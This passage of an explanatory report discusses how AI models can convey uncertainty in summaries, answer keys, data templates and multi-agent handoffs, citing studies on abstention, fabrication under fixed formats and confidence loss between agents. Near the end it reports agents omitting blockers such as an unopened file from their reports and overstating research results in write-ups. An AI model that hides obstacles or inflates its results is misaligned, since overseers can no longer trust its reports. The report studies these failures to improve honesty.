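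The two wordings also suggested different reasons for the doubt. After impersonal doubt, 51.5% of participants attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% after first-person doubt. Participants thought of the AI's own limitations more often after first-person doubt (20.7%) than after impersonal doubt (7.4%). The wording should therefore match the kind of doubt in the claim record. For example, "Researchers disagree" suits the mechanism of drug X, and "the AI model was unsure of the date" suits a date the model didn't recall reliably.

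Microsoft's design guidance *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends phrases such as "I am not entirely certain that…" for AI products, and advises testing them with users because they can backfire. If such a phrase is copied from a chat onto a slide, "I" would seem to mean the presenter instead of the AI, which is the same problem the Iraq drafters had with "we".

Giving a range for an uncertain number seems to reduce trust less than a verbal warning does. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others also saw a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The statement lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard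 deviations and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The range had no significant effect on either.

The range may have kept people's trust partly because it raised the perceived uncertainty of the number by only 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 1.17 for the statement. In a second experiment, making the range wider did not make the number seem more uncertain. Readers without background knowledge may not know whether a range is wide, so it helps to add a few words, such as "a wide range for a trial of this size". The answer about drug X gives no range for "about two days", and the converter should not invent one.

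### Trust and the cost of over-hedging

Findings on trust are mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes one study in which the words "estimated" and "around" had no effect on trust in a number, and another in which giving predicted Covid-19 deaths as a range lowered general trust in scientists. Kim and colleagues found that doubt expressed in the first person reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while doubt expressed impersonally did not reduce it. Some loss of trust is a reasonable response to a tool that is wrong half the time, so it doesn't show that expressing doubt was a mistake.

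Press officers have a related worry that caveats will put journalists off. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found no sign that they do. Of the releases with a caveat about a causal claim, 63% led to news coverage, compared with 47% of those without. For advice, the figures were 48% with a caveat and 56% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Adams and colleagues also found no loss of coverage.

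A more direct harm of over-hedging is that people reject correct information. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, impersonal doubt raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. When it was right, the same wording lowered their accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. First-person doubt had smaller effects in both directions. Hedging is worthwhile if the hedges mostly go on answers that are likely to be wrong. Putting "possibly" in front of the drug's licensing date would make people more likely to reject the date, with almost no benefit.

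Steyvers and colleagues also tested wording that does follow the model's confidence. They selected the responses in their experiment where people had seen "not sure" for a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" for a medium one or "sure" for a high one. These people's estimates of the model's accuracy matched its actual accuracy better than those of people who had seen its usual explanations. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. A summary can help readers find a better answer by naming something to check.

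Readers' preferences are a poor guide to how much doubt to express. Xu reports that when an AI model helped people play the word game Codenames, a medium level of expressed uncertainty produced better trust, satisfaction and performance than a high or low one, regardless of the model's accuracy. A converter that aimed for a medium level would hedge every claim moderately, so the 99% claim and the 40% claim would sound alike again.

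### Drug X in 60 words and on one slide

This summary is exactly 60 words long:

> In two trials in adults, drug X cut migraine by about two days a month. Nobody knows whether drug X is safe in pregnancy. A few case reports suggest that drug X raises blood pressure (AI estimate: 40% likely to be true). Drug X probably works by blocking receptor R, though researchers disagree. The original AI answer named no sources.

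The patient version leaves out the licensing date because patients have no use for it. It also leaves out the 95% figure for the migraine claim, because "two trials in adults" gives a better idea of the claim's limits and because readers might mistake the figure for a statistical result from the trials. For the mechanism, "probably" and "researchers disagree" replace the 70% figure. This is less precise, but little depends on this claim.

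The 40% stays because "may" alone is too vague, but it needs the words "likely to be true", or readers could think 40% of patients get high blood pressure. Repeating "drug X" instead of writing "it" adds three words but lets people copy each sentence on its own. Someone who does that loses only the last sentence.

The slide has less room, so the mechanism moves to the notes:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
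| Title | Drug X cut migraine in two adult trials; safety in pregnancy unknown |
| Bullet | Drug X cut migraine by about 2 days a month in two trials in adults |
| Bullet | Nobody knows whether drug X is safe in pregnancy |
| Bullet | Drug X may raise blood pressure: a few case reports, 40% likely to be true (AI estimate) |
| Small print | Source: AI answer that named no studies. Check for new pregnancy studies before reuse. |
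| Speaker notes | Licensed in 2019. Probably works by blocking receptor R, though researchers disagree. |

The title repeats the two points a hurried reader most needs, the limited evidence of benefit and the gap in knowledge about pregnancy. Exporting the slide as an image removes the licensing date and the mechanism, but nothing left on the slide depends on them. The reminder to check for new studies is in small print because it is for whoever reuses the slide. The pregnancy bullet is clear without it.

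## Choosing whether to comply, mark, leave out or decline

Users sometimes ask for an artifact with no caveats at all. A teacher might want a 40-item answer key on migraine medicines with "just the answers, no notes", when the AI model is almost certain of 32 answers and has doubts about the other eight. The model could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | What the teacher gets | What a colleague who borrows the key sees |
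|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | 40 plain answers | 40 plain answers |
| Comply, with reservations in the chat | 40 plain answers and a message naming the doubtful eight | 40 plain answers |
| Mark the doubtful items | 32 plain answers and 8 marked ones | The same |
| Leave them blank | 32 answers and 8 blanks | The same |
| Ask about the purpose | A question, then one of the other responses | Depends on the reply |
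| Decline the format | An explanation, perhaps with an offer of something else | Nothing |

### Arguments for restraint and for compliance

One argument for restraint is that an answer key affects students, who never see the caveats in the chat. A key also implies that somebody has checked the answers, and a neat format strengthens that impression without justifying it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested how well 21 models filled in data templates. Every model produced a valid file more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

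On the other hand, the teacher may know that AI models make mistakes and may plan to check the key against a textbook. The teacher may also need bare answers for a practical reason, such as a grading program that accepts nothing else. The teacher is responsible for how the key is used and can delete any marks, so a model that insists on them can't guarantee that students will benefit. If the model refuses altogether, the teacher may get an unmarked key from another tool.

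The point about later edits is a better argument against refusing than against marking. Marking leaves the decision with the teacher, who can delete eight unwanted asterisks in a minute but couldn't work out which eight of 40 plain answers were doubtful.

The weight of each argument depends on the artifact. For the teacher's key, the argument about third parties is strong, because students bear much of the harm from a mistake. The teacher's plan to review the key is less reassuring, since people often ask for a key to save time. But marking uncertain answers addresses both concerns, so neither justifies refusing to write the key.

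The user of a private study deck is also its reader, has seen the caveats, and may be happy with a rough deck. Caveats in the chat are enough if the user acts on them that day, but over months of review the user forgets them. Decks also get shared, and the De Novo article describes a plan to share one. Tagging the few doubtful cards takes little effort and addresses both problems.

The case for a clean format is strongest when a program will read the file, since one unexpected word can stop the program. But such a file also most needs some signal of doubt, because possibly no one will look at it and notice that an entry seems odd. A caveat in the chat doesn't help if the program runs unattended.

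The solution is to give the format a way to record uncertainty. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a template for hospital discharge notes in which some fields take three values, so a program can distinguish a feature that was considered and rejected from one the note doesn't mention. For drug X, the pregnancy field could accept "safe", "unsafe", "not known" and "not checked". A blank could mean "not known", "not checked" or that the model skipped the field. When scoring models, *ExtractBench* (2026) similarly counts a field marked as empty separately from one that is absent from the output.

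### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks

The 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contained principles that could conflict over a request like the teacher's. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" as a default, alongside supporting the different needs of chat and "programmatic use", meaning output for software to read.

That version also had a setting for requests with no person in the conversation. DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, a copy of the text, states that models in this setting should "avoid including anything other than the requested content". Developers could override this by asking for notes on uncertainty, but if they didn't, a model that followed the rule strictly would leave those notes out.

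Later versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked the principles by how easily a user can override them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level principle and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override user-level principles, while guidelines are weak defaults that a request can implicitly override.

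Under that ranking, a request for "just the answers" would probably override "Express uncertainty" but not "Do not lie". The model could give receptor R as its best guess without marking it as uncertain. It could not answer "Is drug X safe in pregnancy?" with a flat "no", which would be a lie because nobody has established this.

The latest version of the Model Spec came out on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the document now rests on five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another change favours clean output, as OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules and wants style to depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's German news article *OpenAIs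 Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

It is therefore unclear whether the conflict has been resolved. One of the document's main values now includes honesty about uncertainty, but that alone doesn't settle what a model should do when a program accepts only an answer. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in practice to the old one.

Two provisions that Mowshowitz describes suggest a reasonable response to the teacher. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every likely meaning where possible. Here, it could give the teacher both a clean key and a marked copy. If the user might regret a request on reflection, the model should raise the problem but leave the decision to the user.

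The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and KIberblick quotes its statement that models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document. So anyone who relies on a model to mark uncertainty in a particular format needs to test the model in that format.

### Whether fixed formats make models answer when they shouldn't

Most tests of abstention let models reply in ordinary prose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Abstention increased when a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) described when not to answer.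 Every reply was in prose, so these results don't show how a fixed format affects abstention.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) varied only the answer format. Thirteen models received social-media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in prose, in a data template that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a template that required a definite value in every field. The table shows how often they invented a reaction in each format.

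| Model | Prose | Template allowing "insufficient evidence" | Template requiring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the format itself causes models to invent answers. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction in prose but always did when the template required one. The open-weight models mostly invented reactions in prose too. Haiku invented fewer with the strict template than in prose because it refused to fill in the template.

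If a template has no way to express doubt, a model can only invent an answer or break the format. The 100% figures show which the models did, but we can infer little from them about whether the models recognized that the evidence was missing.

The type of field also mattered. In a second test, models filled in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. When GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a list, it made up an answer in all 20 trials. When it had to enter a quotation as free text, it wrote each time that none was available. Given the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly. Lists of permitted answers therefore need an option such as "not known", because they lack the room for a caveat that a free-text field has.

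Telling the model not to guess may not be enough. When the template required an answer, an instruction not to infer people's feelings made no difference for four of the six models tested, though each model had only ten trials. A designer also can't assume that a model will use an "insufficient evidence" option, since the open-weight models mostly ignored it.

Requests for a fixed number of items cause a similar problem. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to list items from 558 real documents, such as the requests in an email. In the main comparison, the documents contained fewer items than the template's minimum of three or five. Stating that minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. One email contained a single request, but a model told to find at least three also listed an ordinary sentence and the sign-off, "Thanks,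 Alan".

When software forced the model to meet the minimum, 90.1% of the lists were too long. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this only to 51.0%. About half of the added entries would have passed a check for whether they appeared in the source, because most were real text from the document. Someone who asks for 40 flashcards from notes that support only 30 may get padding that is just as hard to spot. Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but they then missed more of the real items.

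Giving models the option to abstain can also lead them to abstain too often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true/false logic questions, all of which had a definite answer. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had a similar effect. Adding "Unknown" to four-option multiple-choice questions made little difference.

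When the models had to answer the questions they had skipped, they were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models could have answered. But the same models were right about 79% of the time on the full set, so the skipped questions were harder than average and "Unknown" still carried some information. An accuracy of 66% is also too low for an answer key that doesn't mark guesses. A marked guess would be more useful than a blank, since about two in three guesses would be right.

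When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always responded that the question had no answer. A blank labelled "unknown" may therefore mean only that the model couldn't answer, so someone should check whether an answer exists before telling students that nobody knows it.

### The 40-item key in numbers

Suppose the model gives 32 of the teacher's answers a 99% chance of being right and the other eight a 70% chance. Suppose also that these figures are calibrated and that the answers are right or wrong independently of one another. The expected number of errors is

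32 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.30 = 0.32 + 2.40 = 2.72.

The chance that the whole key is faultless is

0.99³² × 0.70⁸ ≈ 0.725 × 0.058 ≈ 0.042, or about 4%.

If the model supplied only keys that were probably free of errors, it would have to refuse this one, even though about 37 of the 40 answers are right. Marking the eight doubtful answers is much more useful, because they account for 2.40 of the 2.72 expected errors, or 88%. A teacher who checks only those eight does a fifth of the work and can expect to find an error in every three or four checks, compared with one in about 100 among the unmarked answers. There is a 72% chance that all 32 unmarked answers are right.

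The 4% chance of a faultless key assumes that the answers are independent, an assumption the 2.72 and the 88% don't need. If all eight doubtful answers rested on the same disputed theory, they might be right or wrong together. The chance of a faultless key would then rise to about 51%, but there would be a 30% chance of at least eight errors. Checking the theory once would settle all eight items.

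Poor calibration can change the results much more. The first row of this table shows the calibrated case, and the other rows assume different true accuracies.

| True accuracy of the "99%" items | True accuracy of the "70%" items | Expected errors | Share of errors in the marked items | Chance that all unmarked answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 2.7 | 88% | 72% |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 71% | 72% |
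| 95% | 60% | 4.8 | 67% | 19% |
| 82% | 70% | 8.2 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 93.2% | 93.2% | 2.7 | 20% | 11% |

The 82% in the fourth row is GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in the audit where its stated confidence was about 98%. In that case, a teacher who checked only the marked items would miss 71% of the errors, and the marks could do harm by making the unmarked answers look safe.

In the last row, the key has as many errors as in the calibrated case, but the model's confidence is unrelated to which answers are wrong. Checking the eight marked items would find no more errors than checking any other eight. How useful marking is depends mainly on whether doubtful answers are wrong more often. There is some support for this in the evidence that models are better at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be right than at estimating exact percentages.

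The teacher can test the unmarked answers by checking ten at random. If the answers are 99% accurate, the chance of finding an error is about 10%. If they are 82% accurate, it is about 86%, so an error in the sample is a good reason to check the rest.

### A rule for choosing

A mark is worth adding if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the cost of an unmarked error and *r* the share of marked errors that readers will catch. Let *M* be the cost of the mark, including the time readers spend checking it and the risk that they reject a right answer. The rule is to mark an item when

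p × r × L > M, or equivalently p > M / (r × L).

Suppose an error in the key means 30 minutes of regrading for the teacher, a check takes three minutes, and checking catches 90% of errors. Checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 3 / (0.9 × 30) = 0.11, so the model should mark any answer with less than about an 89% chance of being right. That includes all eight of the 70% items and none of the 99% items. The table shows the expected minutes spent on checking and regrading, ignoring any harm to students.

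| What the teacher does | Confidence calibrated | "99%" items only 82% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the plain key unchecked | 82 | 245 |
| Checks the eight marked items | 41 | 204 |
| Checks all 40 items | 128 | 144 |

If the model refuses, the teacher has to look up all 40 answers, which takes at least 120 minutes. That is about three times as long as the marked key takes when the model's confidence is calibrated. If the "99%" answers are only 82% accurate, checking everything becomes the best choice, but the model can still help by supplying a draft headed "check every answer".

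The intended readers affect both *L* and *r*. A mistake in a private deck may mean ten minutes of relearning for its owner. If a check takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors, the threshold rises to 0.22, and only answers with less than about a 78% chance of being right need a mark. In a leaflet for patients, an error could do harm that far outweighs the effort of any check, so even a 1% chance of being wrong may justify checking. Patients also can't easily check a medical claim, so *r* is low, and the author needs to settle doubtful claims before the leaflet goes out.

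If a program will discard the mark, *r* is zero and no mark is worth adding. The choice is then between an answer and a blank. If *V* is the value of a right answer, leaving the item blank is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × V, or equivalently p > V / (V + L).

If a wrong entry does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should leave an item blank if its chance of being wrong is above 20%. It would leave all eight doubtful entries blank. This works only if the program treats a blank as missing information and not as "no" or zero.

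Asking about the purpose is worthwhile when the reply could change what the model does, as with "Can your program accept a blank?" "Will students see this?" is less useful for the 40-item key, because marking the eight items makes sense either way. When nobody is available to reply, the model should assume that people who haven't seen the chat will read the output, since removing unwanted marks is much easier than reconstructing missing ones.

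### When declining is still right

Declining makes sense when every permitted answer would be false or unsupported. If nobody knows whether drug X is safe in pregnancy and a template accepts only "yes" or "no", either answer would be unsupported. The same applies to a field that requires a quotation from a call nobody transcribed. The model should decline to fill in that field and complete the others if the format allows it.

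If the whole file would be invalid without that field, the model should refuse in a form that software can read. In Usman's test with the phone call, Claude Opus 4.8 returned a small data file giving the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The program still couldn't use it as a normal record, but a developer could see what had gone wrong. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, which a program would probably treat as a crash.

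A model should also decline to present a set of answers as an answer key when most of them are little better than guesses. If 30 of the 40 answers had a 50% chance of being right, the key would contain about 15 errors, and most items would need a mark. A list of the questions with suggested sources would be more useful.

High stakes can justify declining even when most answers are probably right. Suppose a hospital wants a table of drug doses that a program will apply without anyone checking it, and nobody knows whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Marking uncertain doses would not help because nobody would read the marks, and leaving out the doses the model is least sure of might remove correct ones and keep wrong ones. The model should decline to produce the table for that use, but it could still draft one for a pharmacist to verify.

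Finally, a user may want the marks removed to mislead someone, for example to pass off an unchecked dose table as one that a pharmacist has approved. A request for a clean copy is not evidence of this, because people have many good reasons to want one. But if the user says they intend to mislead someone, the model should refuse to make the clean copy, even if it is 99% sure of every dose.

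## When the reader is another AI system

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task in steps, such as searching the web, filling in a database and writing a report. Each step usually uses the output of the previous one, and different agents may handle different steps. Suppose one agent researches how drug X works and stores the result in a database field called "mechanism". A second agent reads the field to check which medicines are safe to combine with the drug. The field holds a single value, so the first agent has to pick one mechanism, even if another is almost as likely.

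The table shows three views the first agent might have had. The middle row is claim C, with the remaining 30% split between an invented rival (receptor S) and everything else.

| First agent's view | Receptor R | Receptor S | Another mechanism | Value stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 95% | 3% | 2% | Receptor R |
| Claim C | 70% | 20% | 10% | Receptor R |
| Near-tie | 36% | 34% | 30% | Receptor R |

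A patient asks about taking drug X with a medicine that acts on receptor S. The second agent reports no conflict in all three cases because the database entry is "receptor R" each time, even though the chance that the two medicines share a receptor ranges from 3% to 34%.

Search queries can hide doubt in the same way. If an agent searches for "drug X receptor R interactions", many of the results will be based on the assumption that the mechanism is real, and the next agent may mistake them for evidence of it. A memory note can hide an ambiguity in the question. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking up where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard both composed it. If the agent notes only that Zimmer composed the music and was born in Germany, the note gives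 the next component no sign that the question was ambiguous.

### Confidence laundering

Shi and colleagues use *confidence laundering* for what happens when an uncertain decision becomes a well-formed output, such as a valid query or a complete data record, and the next component relies on it too heavily. They argue that better uncertainty estimates at each step won't solve this, because the next component can't act on uncertainty that isn't passed to it.

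A confidence figure shows the second agent which stored values are worth checking again. Without one, nothing in the field prompts the agent to research the mechanism again, and rechecking every value would defeat the purpose of storing them. If the agent does recheck a value, a fresh look at the evidence may be more useful than the first agent's doubts.

The researchers tested what different handoffs preserve. They had Qwen-1.5B, a very small open model, answer questions that require combining several facts, using web search. They ran each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. A question counted as uncertain if its answers were spread over many groups. A second component then had to identify the uncertain questions from what the model passed on. The table includes the AUROC, which is the chance of ranking a random uncertain question above a random certain one (0.5 is guessing).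 *Hidden states* are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text.

| Passed on with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| An uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| A description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. About 79% of the 600 questions were uncertain by a strict definition. If the same definition applied here, always answering "uncertain" would have been right about 79% of the time, and only the hidden states gave clearly better accuracy. Question difficulty didn't help predict uncertainty, since the model was uncertain about 78% of the easy questions and 77% of the hard ones.

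The result for the score is also weak evidence against using numbers. The researchers defined an uncertain question by how widely its 20 answers were spread, which is itself a number. The second component would have done almost perfectly if it had been given that number, so the test shows only that the score it received was poor. The real advantage of hidden states is that they are available after one answer, whereas measuring the spread takes 20.

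The test measured whether the second component could detect doubt, not whether it then made better decisions. In a separate comparison, Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested was less overconfident when the material it received came with an uncertainty signal.

### Hidden states or readable text

The simplest way for a system to use hidden states is to train a small program to turn them into a risk score, though this discards most of the detail. A system can also condense them into a few vectors and add these to the next model's input, or pass part of the internal state directly.

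People can read only the score. A pharmacist who audits the drug X database can understand and correct "disputed, about 70% likely", but not a list of numbers taken from inside a model. Many companies also offer their models only through an interface that returns text, and one model generally can't interpret another's hidden states without extra training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest pairing hidden states with a readable summary when people need to inspect the result.

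In their test, a description in words improved AUROC about two-thirds as much as hidden states did. That is a good result for something people and other models can read. Hidden states make the most sense in a system that runs copies of one open model and hands over many results that nobody will inspect.

### Revising an answer when new evidence arrives

The second agent may also learn something that the first one didn't know. If the database contains only "receptor R", a new study that favours receptor S has no recorded alternative to strengthen. A follow-up by the same group, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, passes on a list of possible answers instead, each with a probability and 64 numbers derived from hidden states. When new evidence arrives, LProp updates each probability with a formula of this form:

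new probability ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability from new evidence] × e^ρ

Here α sets how much weight the new evidence gets, and ρ raises or lowers each answer individually. The method learns from training questions how to set them. For yes/no questions, it keeps α at 0 and relies on ρ.

Suppose the new study alone would give receptor R a probability of 30%, S 60% and other mechanisms 10%. With α at 0.5, averaging these with the inherited figures gives 50%, 40% and 10%. If ρ is 0.5 for S and 0 for the others, S's figure is multiplied by about 1.65. Rescaling to a total of 100% gives 40% for R, 52% for S and 8% for the rest. The second agent can now change the answer to S without the first agent's notes.

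Shi and colleagues tested LProp on four question sets with two small open models. The first agent saw part of the evidence, and the second received the rest in stages. The table compares LProp with whichever of four rival methods did best on each measure. The answer score is the percentage correct, except on HotpotQA, where it measures word overlap with the right answer. AUROC measures how well a method ranked wrong answers as riskier than right ones.

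| Questions | Model | Answer score, best rival | Answer score, LProp | AUROC, best rival | AUROC, LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no) | Qwen3-8B | 78.7 | 83.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| BoolQ (yes/no) | Mistral-7B | 71.9 | 80.1 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no) | Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 72.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no) | Mistral-7B | 59.2 | 65.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| MMLU mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 89.2 | 89.5 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
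| MMLU mathematics | Mistral-7B | 46.8 | 58.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA (open-ended) | Qwen3-8B | 51.3 | 52.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA (open-ended) | Mistral-7B | 29.0 | 40.2 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

LProp also processed the least text. On average, it used 61% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than AUQ, a competing method that keeps written confidence and explanations in memory and has the model reflect on them. That figure leaves out the work of extracting and storing hidden states.

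The comparison somewhat favours LProp. It was trained on between 512 and 4,096 questions per setting, while the rival methods were trained only if their design required it. Three of the four rivals were designed to measure uncertainty, not to revise answers, so the researchers added a final reflection step to each. A fairer test of the hidden states compared the full LProp method with versions that passed on only probabilities or a short written summary. With Qwen3-8B, the full method corrected more errors than these versions on all four sets of questions.

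LProp needs access to hidden states and may have to be retrained if the underlying model changes. It also can't recover an answer that the first agent left off the list. If drug X works through receptor T and the list has only R, S and "other", LProp can raise the probability of "other" but can't identify T. A system that exchanges only text can still use part of the idea by storing the main alternatives and their probabilities beside the chosen value.

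### Summaries of summaries

Agents on long tasks often write a short note for whoever continues the work, and the next agent writes its own note from that one. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what is lost in these handovers using 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as which lamp showed the correct setting for a dial. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 5 and began from a different position, so only knowledge of the rules was worth passing on. Every game's rules fit into a 300-character note, and models given such a note nearly always did well.

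In the main comparison, one agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, while a chain of eight agents played once each and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.41 over the last four attempts as a single agent and 3.77 as a chain. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had after three or four attempts.

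Liu then changed one part of the handoff at a time. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores on the ten games where the chain had lost the most:

| What each new agent had | What the writer of the note could read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | Records of every attempt so far | 3.47 |
| Full records of earlier attempts | No note | 4.29 |
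| Its own memory of earlier attempts | No note | 4.24 |

Changing agents did not lower the score, since a new agent with the full records did as well as one that had played every time. Letting the writer read the records recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 points lost, or 70%, without making the note any longer. On the equivalent ten games, the share recovered was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

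These percentages may be somewhat too high because Liu picked the games where the ordinary chain had done worst relative to the single agent, and some of those results were probably bad luck that a new run would not repeat. Across all 56 games, writing from the records still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 61%.

Better instructions did not have the same effect. When the writer was asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, the note scored 1.57, no better than the 1.65 for an ordinary note. A claim record therefore can't be expected to solve the problem alone, since it can't restore an observation that the writer never saw. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that nobody has yet explained.

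The study tracked rules rather than hedges, which may disappear for different reasons. Rules were missing from notes mainly because no single agent had seen enough to work them out, whereas an agent can copy "probably" from the page without understanding the dispute behind it. The finding applies more directly to the evidence that justifies a hedge. For example, if each agent in a series reads one case report of high blood pressure in someone taking drug X, each might leave it out of the note as a coincidence. An agent that saw all the reports together would notice the pattern.

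The closest evidence on hedges themselves comes from Belem and colleagues, who found that radiology sentences drifted towards certainty when models repeatedly paraphrased them. Nobody has tested whether writing each version from the original would prevent this drift, but it should at least stop one version's errors from passing into the next.

The original record can also become too long to use well. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) compared one agent that reconciled a whole ledger with a series of agents that handled five transactions each. The single agent grew less accurate as material accumulated, while the series lost some information at each handoff. They measured both effects and used them to predict that the series would do better on tasks longer than about ten steps. It did at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), but they tested only one model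 and one task. For a long project, a sensible compromise is to keep short notes and link each claim to the part of the record it came from, so that the next writer can reread that part.

### Agents' reports to people

The last handoff in a chain is often a report to a person, and it can omit a problem the agent ran into. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. Instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

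Suppose an agent has to summarize both trials of drug X but can open only one of the files. If it writes "The trials found two fewer migraine days a month", the sentence sounds like a summary of both. Comparing a later slide with the report would not reveal the problem, because the report never mentioned the unopened file. Someone would have to check the log of files the agent opened. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", a term that suggests intent, but an incomplete report can mislead its reader even without it.

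The instructions in Codex may have worked better than Liu's because the agents had the information they needed. An agent that fails to open a file has that failure in its recent history and can report it when told to. In Liu's games, the agents often lacked the information to write a better note.

Agents can also overstate what they achieved. Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Claude Fable 5 managed 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. A reader can guard against this by asking for the measured result and the comparison figure, which are harder to inflate than a description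 such as "a substantial improvement".

### A minimal handoff record

A handoff record can be shorter than the full claim record, because the next component needs only enough to decide whether to use a value, check it or ask for help. Five fields are enough for most claims:

| Field | Claim C | Claim E |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Blocks receptor R; alternatives are receptor S (20%) and other mechanisms (10%) | Safety in pregnancy not known |
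| Confidence | 70%, stated by the model | No figure for safety |
| Kind of doubt | Disputed | No evidence found |
| Source | Original AI answer (link); no studies named | Original AI answer (link); no studies named |
| What would change it | A study comparing the drug's effects on receptors R and S | Any study of use in pregnancy |

The confidence field should include where the number came from, because agents' own figures can be unreliable. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. "Seven of ten repeated answers agreed" is therefore more useful to the next agent than "70%" alone.

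Even accurate figures for each step aren't enough to calculate the chance that the whole task succeeds, because steps that rely on the same fact may be right or wrong together, like the doubtful answers in the 40-item key. The source field helps identify these steps.

What the next agent should do depends on the kind of doubt. It should search if a source is missing and ask the user if the request is ambiguous. Because claim C is disputed, an agent checking for drug interactions should consider both receptors. For the medicine that acts on receptor S, it could report "possible interaction; mechanism disputed" instead of "no conflict".

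If a program accepts only the value, the developer can store the other fields in a separate table under the same record number. The receiving agent then has to look them up, so the system should look them up automatically for any value that could cause harm. An agent that passes the value on should copy the whole record. It should change the confidence only when it has new evidence, and add the source of that evidence to the record.

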